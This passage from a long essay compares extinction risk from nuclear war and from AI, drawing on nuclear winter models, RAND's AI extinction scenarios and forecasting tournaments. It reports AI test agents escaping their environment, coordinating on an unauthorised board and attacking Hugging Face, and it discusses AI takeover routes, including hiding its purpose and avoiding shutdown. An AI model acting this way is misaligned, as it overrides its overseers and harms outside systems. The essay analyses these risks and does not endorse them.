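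These scenarios are the source of the widely repeated estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The India-Pakistan estimate applies only if at least 250 weapons are used, each six or seven times as powerful as those in the smallest scenario.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that food trade stops. In the same calculation, ending all food trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5% of people unfed, or some 350 million. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where feeding people grain meant for animals offsets part of the loss. The top row therefore reflects the end of trade at least as much as the loss of sunlight. If countries shared all their food evenly, wasted none of it and fed all their animal grain to humans, everyone could eat even with 47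 Tg of soot in the air. At 150 Tg, no amount of sharing would be enough, because the world's food supply would fall by about 77%.

Xia and colleagues left out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, all of which could lower the toll. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive farmland and stronger ultraviolet light, which could raise it.

### How much soot would rise

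The most disputed quantity is *h*, the share of soot that rises above the weather. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. Earlier researchers had assumed that 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but Reisner's team simulated the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometres and soon came down. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

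They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and the result was close to what the earlier studies had found. The two camps therefore largely agree on what soot does at that height, but disagree about whether it would get there. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes this disagreement to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire. In a firestorm, such as the one at Hiroshima, many fires merge, and air rushes in from all sides and rises in one tall column. A wind-driven fire that advances along a front sends its smoke up less forcefully.

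Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong kind of fire. They said the simulated area held too little fuel, more like a suburb than a city centre, and the winds were too strong. They also objected that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes and ignored the heat released by condensing water vapour. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues answered with further runs with a range of fuel loads. They argued that their winds were gentle enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They agreed that no firestorm had formed, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They accepted that the effect of condensation needs more research.

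That may be a large concession, because when vapour in a smoke plume condenses, the heat pushes the smoke higher, as happens in a thunderstorm. Later simulations of firestorms found that a relative humidity of about 50% was enough for soot to reach the stratosphere, and most of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. But the same clouds can rain the soot back out. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, treats this as a major unknown.

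Fuel may matter even more. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, varied the amount of fuel that burns. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot came down quickly and the climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and a hundred fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the earth cooled. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much fuel a modern city contains, which researchers could measure.

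They also disagree about how long the soot would last. If it decays at a steady rate, the share left after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*τ*),

where *τ* is the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, put *τ* at 8.7 years, which would leave 56% of the soot after five years. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a different climate model with 12 to 24 Tg of soot. More than two-thirds of it never rose above about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. For the rest, *τ* was about 3.5 years in most of their runs, which would leave 24% after five. They also found a brief warming in the first summer that no earlier study had reported, though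 one reviewer of the preprint doubted that this result was robust.

Some alarming results come from simulations that avoid the dispute by assuming the soot is already in the stratosphere. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) describes years of disruption after even a small nuclear war. The simulation starts with 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, according to *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026). The northern hemisphere then cools by about 1 °C on average in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. These are estimates of the effects of 5 Tg of soot, and they do not establish whether a small war in that region would produce that much.

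Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it, as they did in the 1980s. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their scientists' judgment, since a nuclear first strike makes little sense if the smoke would cause famine in the attacking country. This is a good reason to check their work, but it does not make their arguments about concrete buildings wrong. The Livermore study also does not fit the pattern well, because it found that fires with enough fuel do cool the planet.

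The National Academies committee did not decide which of the competing studies was right. It ran no models of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty grows at every step of the causal chain and is greatest for the fires and the response of human societies. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Military planners would more likely use about half of an arsenal than all of it, so the committee proposed assuming 2,000 warheads for a large war between major powers.

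That is less than half the 4,400 in Xia's largest scenario, which exceeds the 4,012 warheads that SIPRI counts as deployed worldwide. If soot scaled in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 Tg, between the last two rows of the table. This estimate is very rough, because an attacker who hit the densest cities first would produce more soot per weapon, and one who aimed at missile silos would produce far less. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

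### Extinction or collapse

In the largest scenario, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in Xia's calculation still have food at the end of the second year. That is roughly the world's population in the middle of the nineteenth century. Australia does far better than most countries because its wheat holds up, and New Zealand is also less badly affected. However, the count stops before harvests reach their lowest point in years three and four, so more people could starve later.

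*Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to wipe out humanity directly. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) is less reassuring. It announces an October 2026 lecture by Brian Toon, another of Xia's co-authors, who helped start this line of research. It says that environmental change and social breakdown after a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone on the planet. It also describes the asteroid impact that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago as a similar but more extreme event.

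A death toll "approaching" everyone is still far short of extinction. Famine would have to reach every island and fishing village, and last until no remaining group was large enough to raise the next generation. None of the simulations above produces that outcome. A second disaster might kill a weakened population, but that is a separate scenario with its own probability.

Collapse is much easier to imagine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems and sharply raise food prices far from any explosion, because these systems depend on one another and have little spare capacity. Governments would be overwhelmed when people most needed them.

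Survival might then depend on preparation. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) explores diets built on foods that could still be produced with 150 Tg of soot in the sky, but producing them at scale would depend on how much industry, energy and trade survived. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) calculates which hardy crops could feed New Zealand on the least land if all trade ended. New Zealand is one of the places most likely to survive, but it does not now grow enough of these crops to feed its people. Its farmers would have to plant far more, probably without imported fuel or machinery.

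Nobody has modelled how a civilisation would recover in nearly as much detail as the smoke from a nuclear war. A billion survivors with libraries, tools and some working farms would have a much better start than their ancestors did. But they might face decades of war and tyranny, and the recovered world could be much worse than this one. Most of the modelling points to a disaster that could kill billions but would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

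### RAND's attempt to describe extinction by AI

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that became known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It examines three scenarios, involving nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate. These were exercises in expert reasoning, although The Sociable describes them as war games. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

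An AI could use nuclear weapons only by launching them itself or tricking people into doing so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the RAND team thought this impossible at present because command systems have strict safeguards, though that could change if governments brought AI into launch decisions or an AI broke into those systems. Vermeer argues that an AI would probably fail to kill everyone even with every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and spread out, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

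For a biological attack, an AI would need to design a pathogen, get a laboratory to make it, and release it in many places. In RAND's scenario, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, many of them in remote communities that would shut out strangers as soon as they heard the news. The AI would then need to find them. Even so, ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* (2025) reports that the RAND team considered pandemics a bigger threat than the other two routes.

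The third route would require more than ordinary global warming, since people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to get factories to produce huge quantities of gases that trap heat thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide, and keep the factories running while the world grew hotter. This would be hard to do without anyone noticing.

Vermeer infers from these cases that any AI would need to meet four requirements to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that do the killing, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after the people who maintain its power stations were gone. He concludes that AI would find it extremely hard to cause extinction, but he cannot rule it out. He opposes shutting down AI research and favours stronger safety measures.

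### What such a study could miss

The first requirement is the easiest to challenge. Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing the forests they lived in. An AI that needed land, energy and materials for another purpose might do the same to humans. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an AI researcher describes both a sudden takeover by a rogue AI and a slow one in which people hand over one role after another until they have no power left. Neither scenario depends on a particular weapon, so going through a list of weapons cannot rule either out.

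The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) adds that RAND looked at the wrong stage. It argues that the hard part for an AI is gaining control, while most of RAND's obstacles concern what would come later. Once humans had lost control, the AI would probably keep it and could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. It could force some people to kill others, as regimes have done in past genocides with quite simple technology. On this view, the 800,000 survivors of a plague are not safe, because the AI would still be there in later years.

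The most far-reaching objection is that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. A weak chess player facing the best computer program can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Similarly, an expert in 1900 who listed every possible way to destroy a city in a second would have left out nuclear fission. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety, wrote that it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. If this objection is right, we would expect that difficulty.

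No evidence could refute the objection, because its supporters can say AI is dangerous if RAND finds a route and that RAND lacked imagination if it doesn't. In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, dismissed such arguments as "sci-fi". The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. People know that chess programs win from watching games in which both sides start with equal pieces. The same program would lose to a good amateur if it started without its queen and rooks. An AI with no factories or laboratories might be in a similar position, and intelligence alone cannot make an experiment run faster than chemistry allows.

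Neither argument settles whether a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. RAND's work is good evidence that the familiar routes to extinction are hard, especially for an AI that has not already taken control, but it is much weaker evidence that no other routes exist. The argument from unknown methods shows that extinction should not be ruled out, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is, so anyone who gives a high probability must also be relying on something else.

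Researchers can test parts of the dispute, however. They can measure whether AI systems deceive their overseers, break into computers, design dangerous organisms or coordinate with one another, and track how much control over physical equipment companies and armies give them. If AI systems did more of these things and gained more of that control, RAND's requirements would look less demanding, even if nobody wrote a convincing full scenario.

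### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Some of that evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, confirms that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them, so a dangerous act need not start from a wish to do harm. The attack also shows that agents can break into outside systems and work together without permission, which bears on RAND's second and third requirements.

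The incident is much weaker evidence of how bad things could get. The agents attacked computers, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they aimed to kill anyone or could have kept themselves running without human help. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one, while stressing that this is a personal view. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has still not disclosed everything about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since warned that swarms of agents could soon take over much of the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage. That would be a serious disaster, and attacks on hospitals or power grids could kill people, but it would still be far less severe than human extinction.

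### A known mechanism and a disputed one

Both sides of the nuclear debate agree that bombs start fires, that fires make soot, and that enough soot in the stratosphere would ruin harvests, but they disagree about the quantities. A large war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more than 5 billion, depending on how much fuel cities contain, how high the smoke rises, which targets are hit and whether countries share food. Better surveys and fire models would narrow that range, whichever side is right. The number of warheads and the amount of material in cities also limit the damage.

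People disagree about whether an AI system could take control at all, whether it would need to intend harm, and what it would use. No physical limit caps the deaths at some share of humanity, so the worst case is that everyone dies. But that toll is assumed in the definition of the scenario, whereas the estimate of 5 billion deaths from nuclear war comes from a calculation that others can check and dispute. AI's worst case is therefore more severe than nuclear war's, but the evidence that it can happen is much weaker.

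## What forecasters and experts expect

Smoke models and takeover scenarios help people judge how bad a disaster could be, but not how likely it is. To estimate the likelihood, researchers ask people to put numbers on their beliefs. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger defends this practice by arguing that people who debate AI policy already assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the figure they start from. Stating the figure lets others challenge it if it is wrong.

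### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. The other 80 were experts, including well-published AI researchers, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general.

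Participants worked in four stages. They first made their forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and FRI offered prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

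Rewarding accuracy was difficult because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that are good proxies for long-run outcomes. For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This rewards people for understanding each other's views, which helps only if those views are close to the truth.

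The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table shows each group's median forecast for the period to 2100. The first and fourth rows come from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for AI come from Rose Hadshar's write-up of those results with FRI, and the figures for nuclear weapons come from a separate FRI post.

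| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The same 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI and on nuclear weapons. The experts were about 30 AI specialists for the AI rows and 13 nuclear specialists for the nuclear rows, so the right-hand column compares one small group's view of AI with another's view of nuclear war.

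The experts may also be unusual. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably more open than most to strange ideas. FRI warned that its experts did not represent their fields. The 3% figure for AI extinction is therefore a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believed, though people in a biased sample can still be right.

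### When AI ranks above nuclear war

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure suggests that the forecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes and about 2% of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction. These estimates are rough because the median forecasters on the two questions may be different people. Many forecasters argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and leave survivors on Pacific islands or in the Arctic tundra. Some made the same point about AI, but others replied that living somewhere remote would not protect people if an AI used up the resources they need or made the planet uninhabitable.

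The experts ranked AI first at both thresholds. Their estimates differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction and a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear war than about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

The ranking also depends on the period. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and AI 0.01%. They thought nuclear weapons were also ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by then, at 0.001% against 0.0001%. For the period to 2050, they rated AI the more likely cause of extinction, at 0.03% against 0.01%, but nuclear weapons still the more likely cause of a catastrophe, at 1.83% against 0.73%. They could therefore reasonably advise a government to worry about nuclear war for the rest of this decade and about AI for the rest of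 the century.

These forecasts also imply a minimum number of expected deaths. If *C* is the chance of a catastrophe and the world has 8 billion people, at least

*C* × 10% × 8 billion

people can be expected to die. For AI, the superforecasters' 2.13% gives 17 million and the experts' 12% gives 96 million. Spread over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the lower figure comes to about 218,000 deaths a year, nearly as many as organised violence killed in 2025.

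That minimum treats extinction as if it killed only a tenth of humanity. If *E* is the chance of extinction, and every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, a better minimum is

(*C* − *E*) × 0.8 billion + *E* × 8 billion.

| Minimum expected deaths by 2100 | Counting 10% for every catastrophe | Counting extinctions in full |
|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 17 million | 44 million |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 32 million | 37 million |
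| AI, experts | 96 million | 312 million |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 64 million | 104 million |

In the superforecasters' estimates, AI's expected death toll overtakes that of nuclear weapons once extinction is counted as killing everyone. But the lead is small, and it depends on the assumption that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of people. In simulations by Xia and colleagues, a large nuclear war leaves billions without food. If nuclear catastrophes short of extinction killed 2 billion people on average, the expected nuclear toll would rise to about 84 million and overtake AI's again, unless AI catastrophes also killed more than 10%. The forecasters did not say how far above 10% they expected deaths to go, so the tournament's results don't show which risk has the larger expected toll.

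These totals are probably also low because expected deaths should be calculated from the average forecast rather than the median, and in this field a few high answers usually make the average much higher.

The tournament's main figures have a further drawback for a comparison with a world that has superintelligence, because they combine the chance that very capable AI arrives with the danger it would pose if it did. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or that AI had changed the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, this assumption raised the median chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for 2200 was 3%. Among the AI experts, it raised the median for 2100 from 2% to 6%, and the median for 2200 was 7%. Even the superforecasters thought extinction in a world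 with such AI was more than ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

FRI also asked how participants would allocate money and researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. But superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear weapons first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at current spending levels, which doesn't imply that they thought it was the greater danger.

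### Why the two groups did not converge

Four months of discussion, with prize money for persuading others, changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. Some participants blamed anonymous teammates, hasty notes, and replies that came so late that they had forgotten their own reasoning.

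FRI tested whether closer contact would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar specialists whom FRI expected to give at least 10%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued on a forum and held regular video calls, about 35 of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

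The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

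Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement over whether a few people might survive does not explain it either, because the gap remained when FRI asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before the end of 2030 that would change their minds. The best they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. If it did not, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25%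 to just under 23%. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two groups by only about one point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 only partly met the conditions for this crux.

Other events would drive the groups further apart. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030, the concerned group would find that very reassuring, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers had not convinced him when they were worried, so he saw no reason to follow them if they stopped worrying. Expert opinion is therefore a weak way to settle the dispute, because the two groups trust different experts.

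### Bad outcomes short of extinction

The groups agreed much more when FRI asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that at least one of these happens.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
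| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Medians need not add up, which is why the sceptics' first three figures come to more than 30%.)

The concerned group expects most of the danger from AI to fall in this century, which makes it a transition risk. The sceptics' forecasts look more like a state risk of roughly 0.1% a year until 2200 and less after that. Delaying AI to prepare for it could remove most of the danger if the concerned group is right, but if the sceptics are right, a few decades of preparation matter less than how people manage AI over several centuries.

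The sceptics' median chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

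The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one outcome. They gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI by 2100 in a way that caused a large fall in wellbeing, while the concerned group gave 2%. A comparison based only on extinction would not show this difference.

The remaining disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why a more intelligent newcomer would treat humans better. The concerned also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude from this. One noted that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past has no examples of it. Another replied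 that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgment. Both points are fair. The second is a reason to doubt very high estimates, but it hardly supports a figure as low as one in a thousand, because an argument for danger can be weak even if the danger is real.

### How accurate the forecasts have been so far

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

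| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

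The rest of the check does not support the conclusion that the superforecasters must also have underestimated the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Participants who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule of predicting no change, although this rule has an advantage when many questions are about unlikely events.

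The errors do bear on timing. If AI is arriving sooner than superforecasters expected, their forecasts that assume its arrival become more relevant than their headline figures. By their own reasoning, their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 should then rise from about 0.2% towards 1%, but not to 20%. The sceptics of 2023 already thought very capable AI likely this century, and they still put the risk at less than a hundredth of the concerned group's estimate. Speed was only part of the disagreement, and test scores are little evidence of what an AI would want or whether people could stop it.

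Many more of the questions will have answers in 2030, which will allow a better test of the forecasts. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Those answers will still come decades before the longest forecasts can be checked. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of up to two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasting a new technology across eight decades.

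### Ord's estimates and later nuclear forecasts

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains probably the best-known estimates of existential risk. They are one person's judgments, offered as rough orders of magnitude. They cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, through 2120. The superforecasters' figures for diseases come from the survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that openly discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas.

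| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 17% | 1% |

Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk from nuclear war are surprisingly close, but Ord's estimate is 26 times as high for AI and 330 times as high for engineered pathogens. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it as about 5 times as dangerous, so Hadshar overstates their agreement on this ratio in writing that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural dangers. Some of the difference may come from Ord's broader definition, which, unlike the superforecasters', includes a permanent loss of control that left people alive.

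The ratios between a person's estimates are still useful, because people who rate one risk high tend to rate all of them high. In the tournament, those with higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. If pessimism or a habit of using large numbers multiplies all of a person's estimates by the same amount, dividing one estimate by another cancels the effect. The experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on AI extinction, but both thought it roughly five times as likely as nuclear extinction. The two groups therefore agreed more than the headline figures suggest, though both could be making the same mistake.

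Another way to estimate AI risk is to multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, as Hellman did for nuclear war. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people could affordably build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use, and 65% that some of these power-seeking systems would cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. Multiplying these gives about 14%, and his remaining steps reduce that to about 5% for an existential catastrophe. Separating the steps makes it easy to see where critics differ, but every probability is still a judgment.

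The estimates that FRI collected from earlier work vary much more for AI risk than for nuclear war. The nuclear war estimates range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300, while the AI estimates range from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000. Definitions and time periods differ between estimates, but this is true for both risks.

With a spread like this, a single probability may give a false impression of knowledge. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Someone could reasonably put their confidence in rolling a star at 1/6, because only one side is sure to have one, and the possibility of a star at 4/6, because four sides might. CSET argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and not from chance, so decision-makers should see both kinds of number. A range is more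 honest than an average, but it may not help them choose. In the invented example at the start, a 1% chance of AI catastrophe favoured building superintelligence and a 2% chance counted against it, so a range that included both would leave the decision open.

FRI studied nuclear risk separately in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), which asked 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters, mostly superforecasters, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5%, or about 0.24% a year, and the median forecaster gave 1%. The experts' annual figure falls within the range from Hellman's chain for a full-scale war.

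The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. That would require about 80 times as many deaths, yet they thought it more likely. The five extra years cannot explain this. The two groups contained different people, and the tournament took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have raised its estimates. Whatever the cause, the difference between forecasts of 1% and 2% deserves little weight.

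### How AI researchers divide the possible outcomes

All these questions concern disasters, but AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, has also asked about good outcomes. It asks respondents to assume that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad (e.g. human extinction).

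In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median probabilities for the outcome of advanced AI were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median for extremely bad was again 5%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

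These answers vary with the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, the median was 5%. When they asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents probably gave the higher number because the mention of losing control brought a vivid story to mind.

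FRI found a far larger effect in a survey of the public. People who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee said this probably affected tournament participants less, since superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most experts had already formed a view. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. The lowest estimates are probably the least reliable, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1%" as the smallest number that comes naturally.

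Even if the 2016 medians are roughly right, they do not show that advanced AI is worth the risk. Grace and colleagues did not ask how likely the same outcomes would be without it. Also, a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome outweighs a 5% chance of an extremely bad one only if the bad outcome is less than four times as bad as the good one is good. Many people would say extinction is far more than four times as bad, while others, thinking of the lives AI might save, would disagree.

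## Strategic arguments on whether AI brings war or peace

### Why states fight at all

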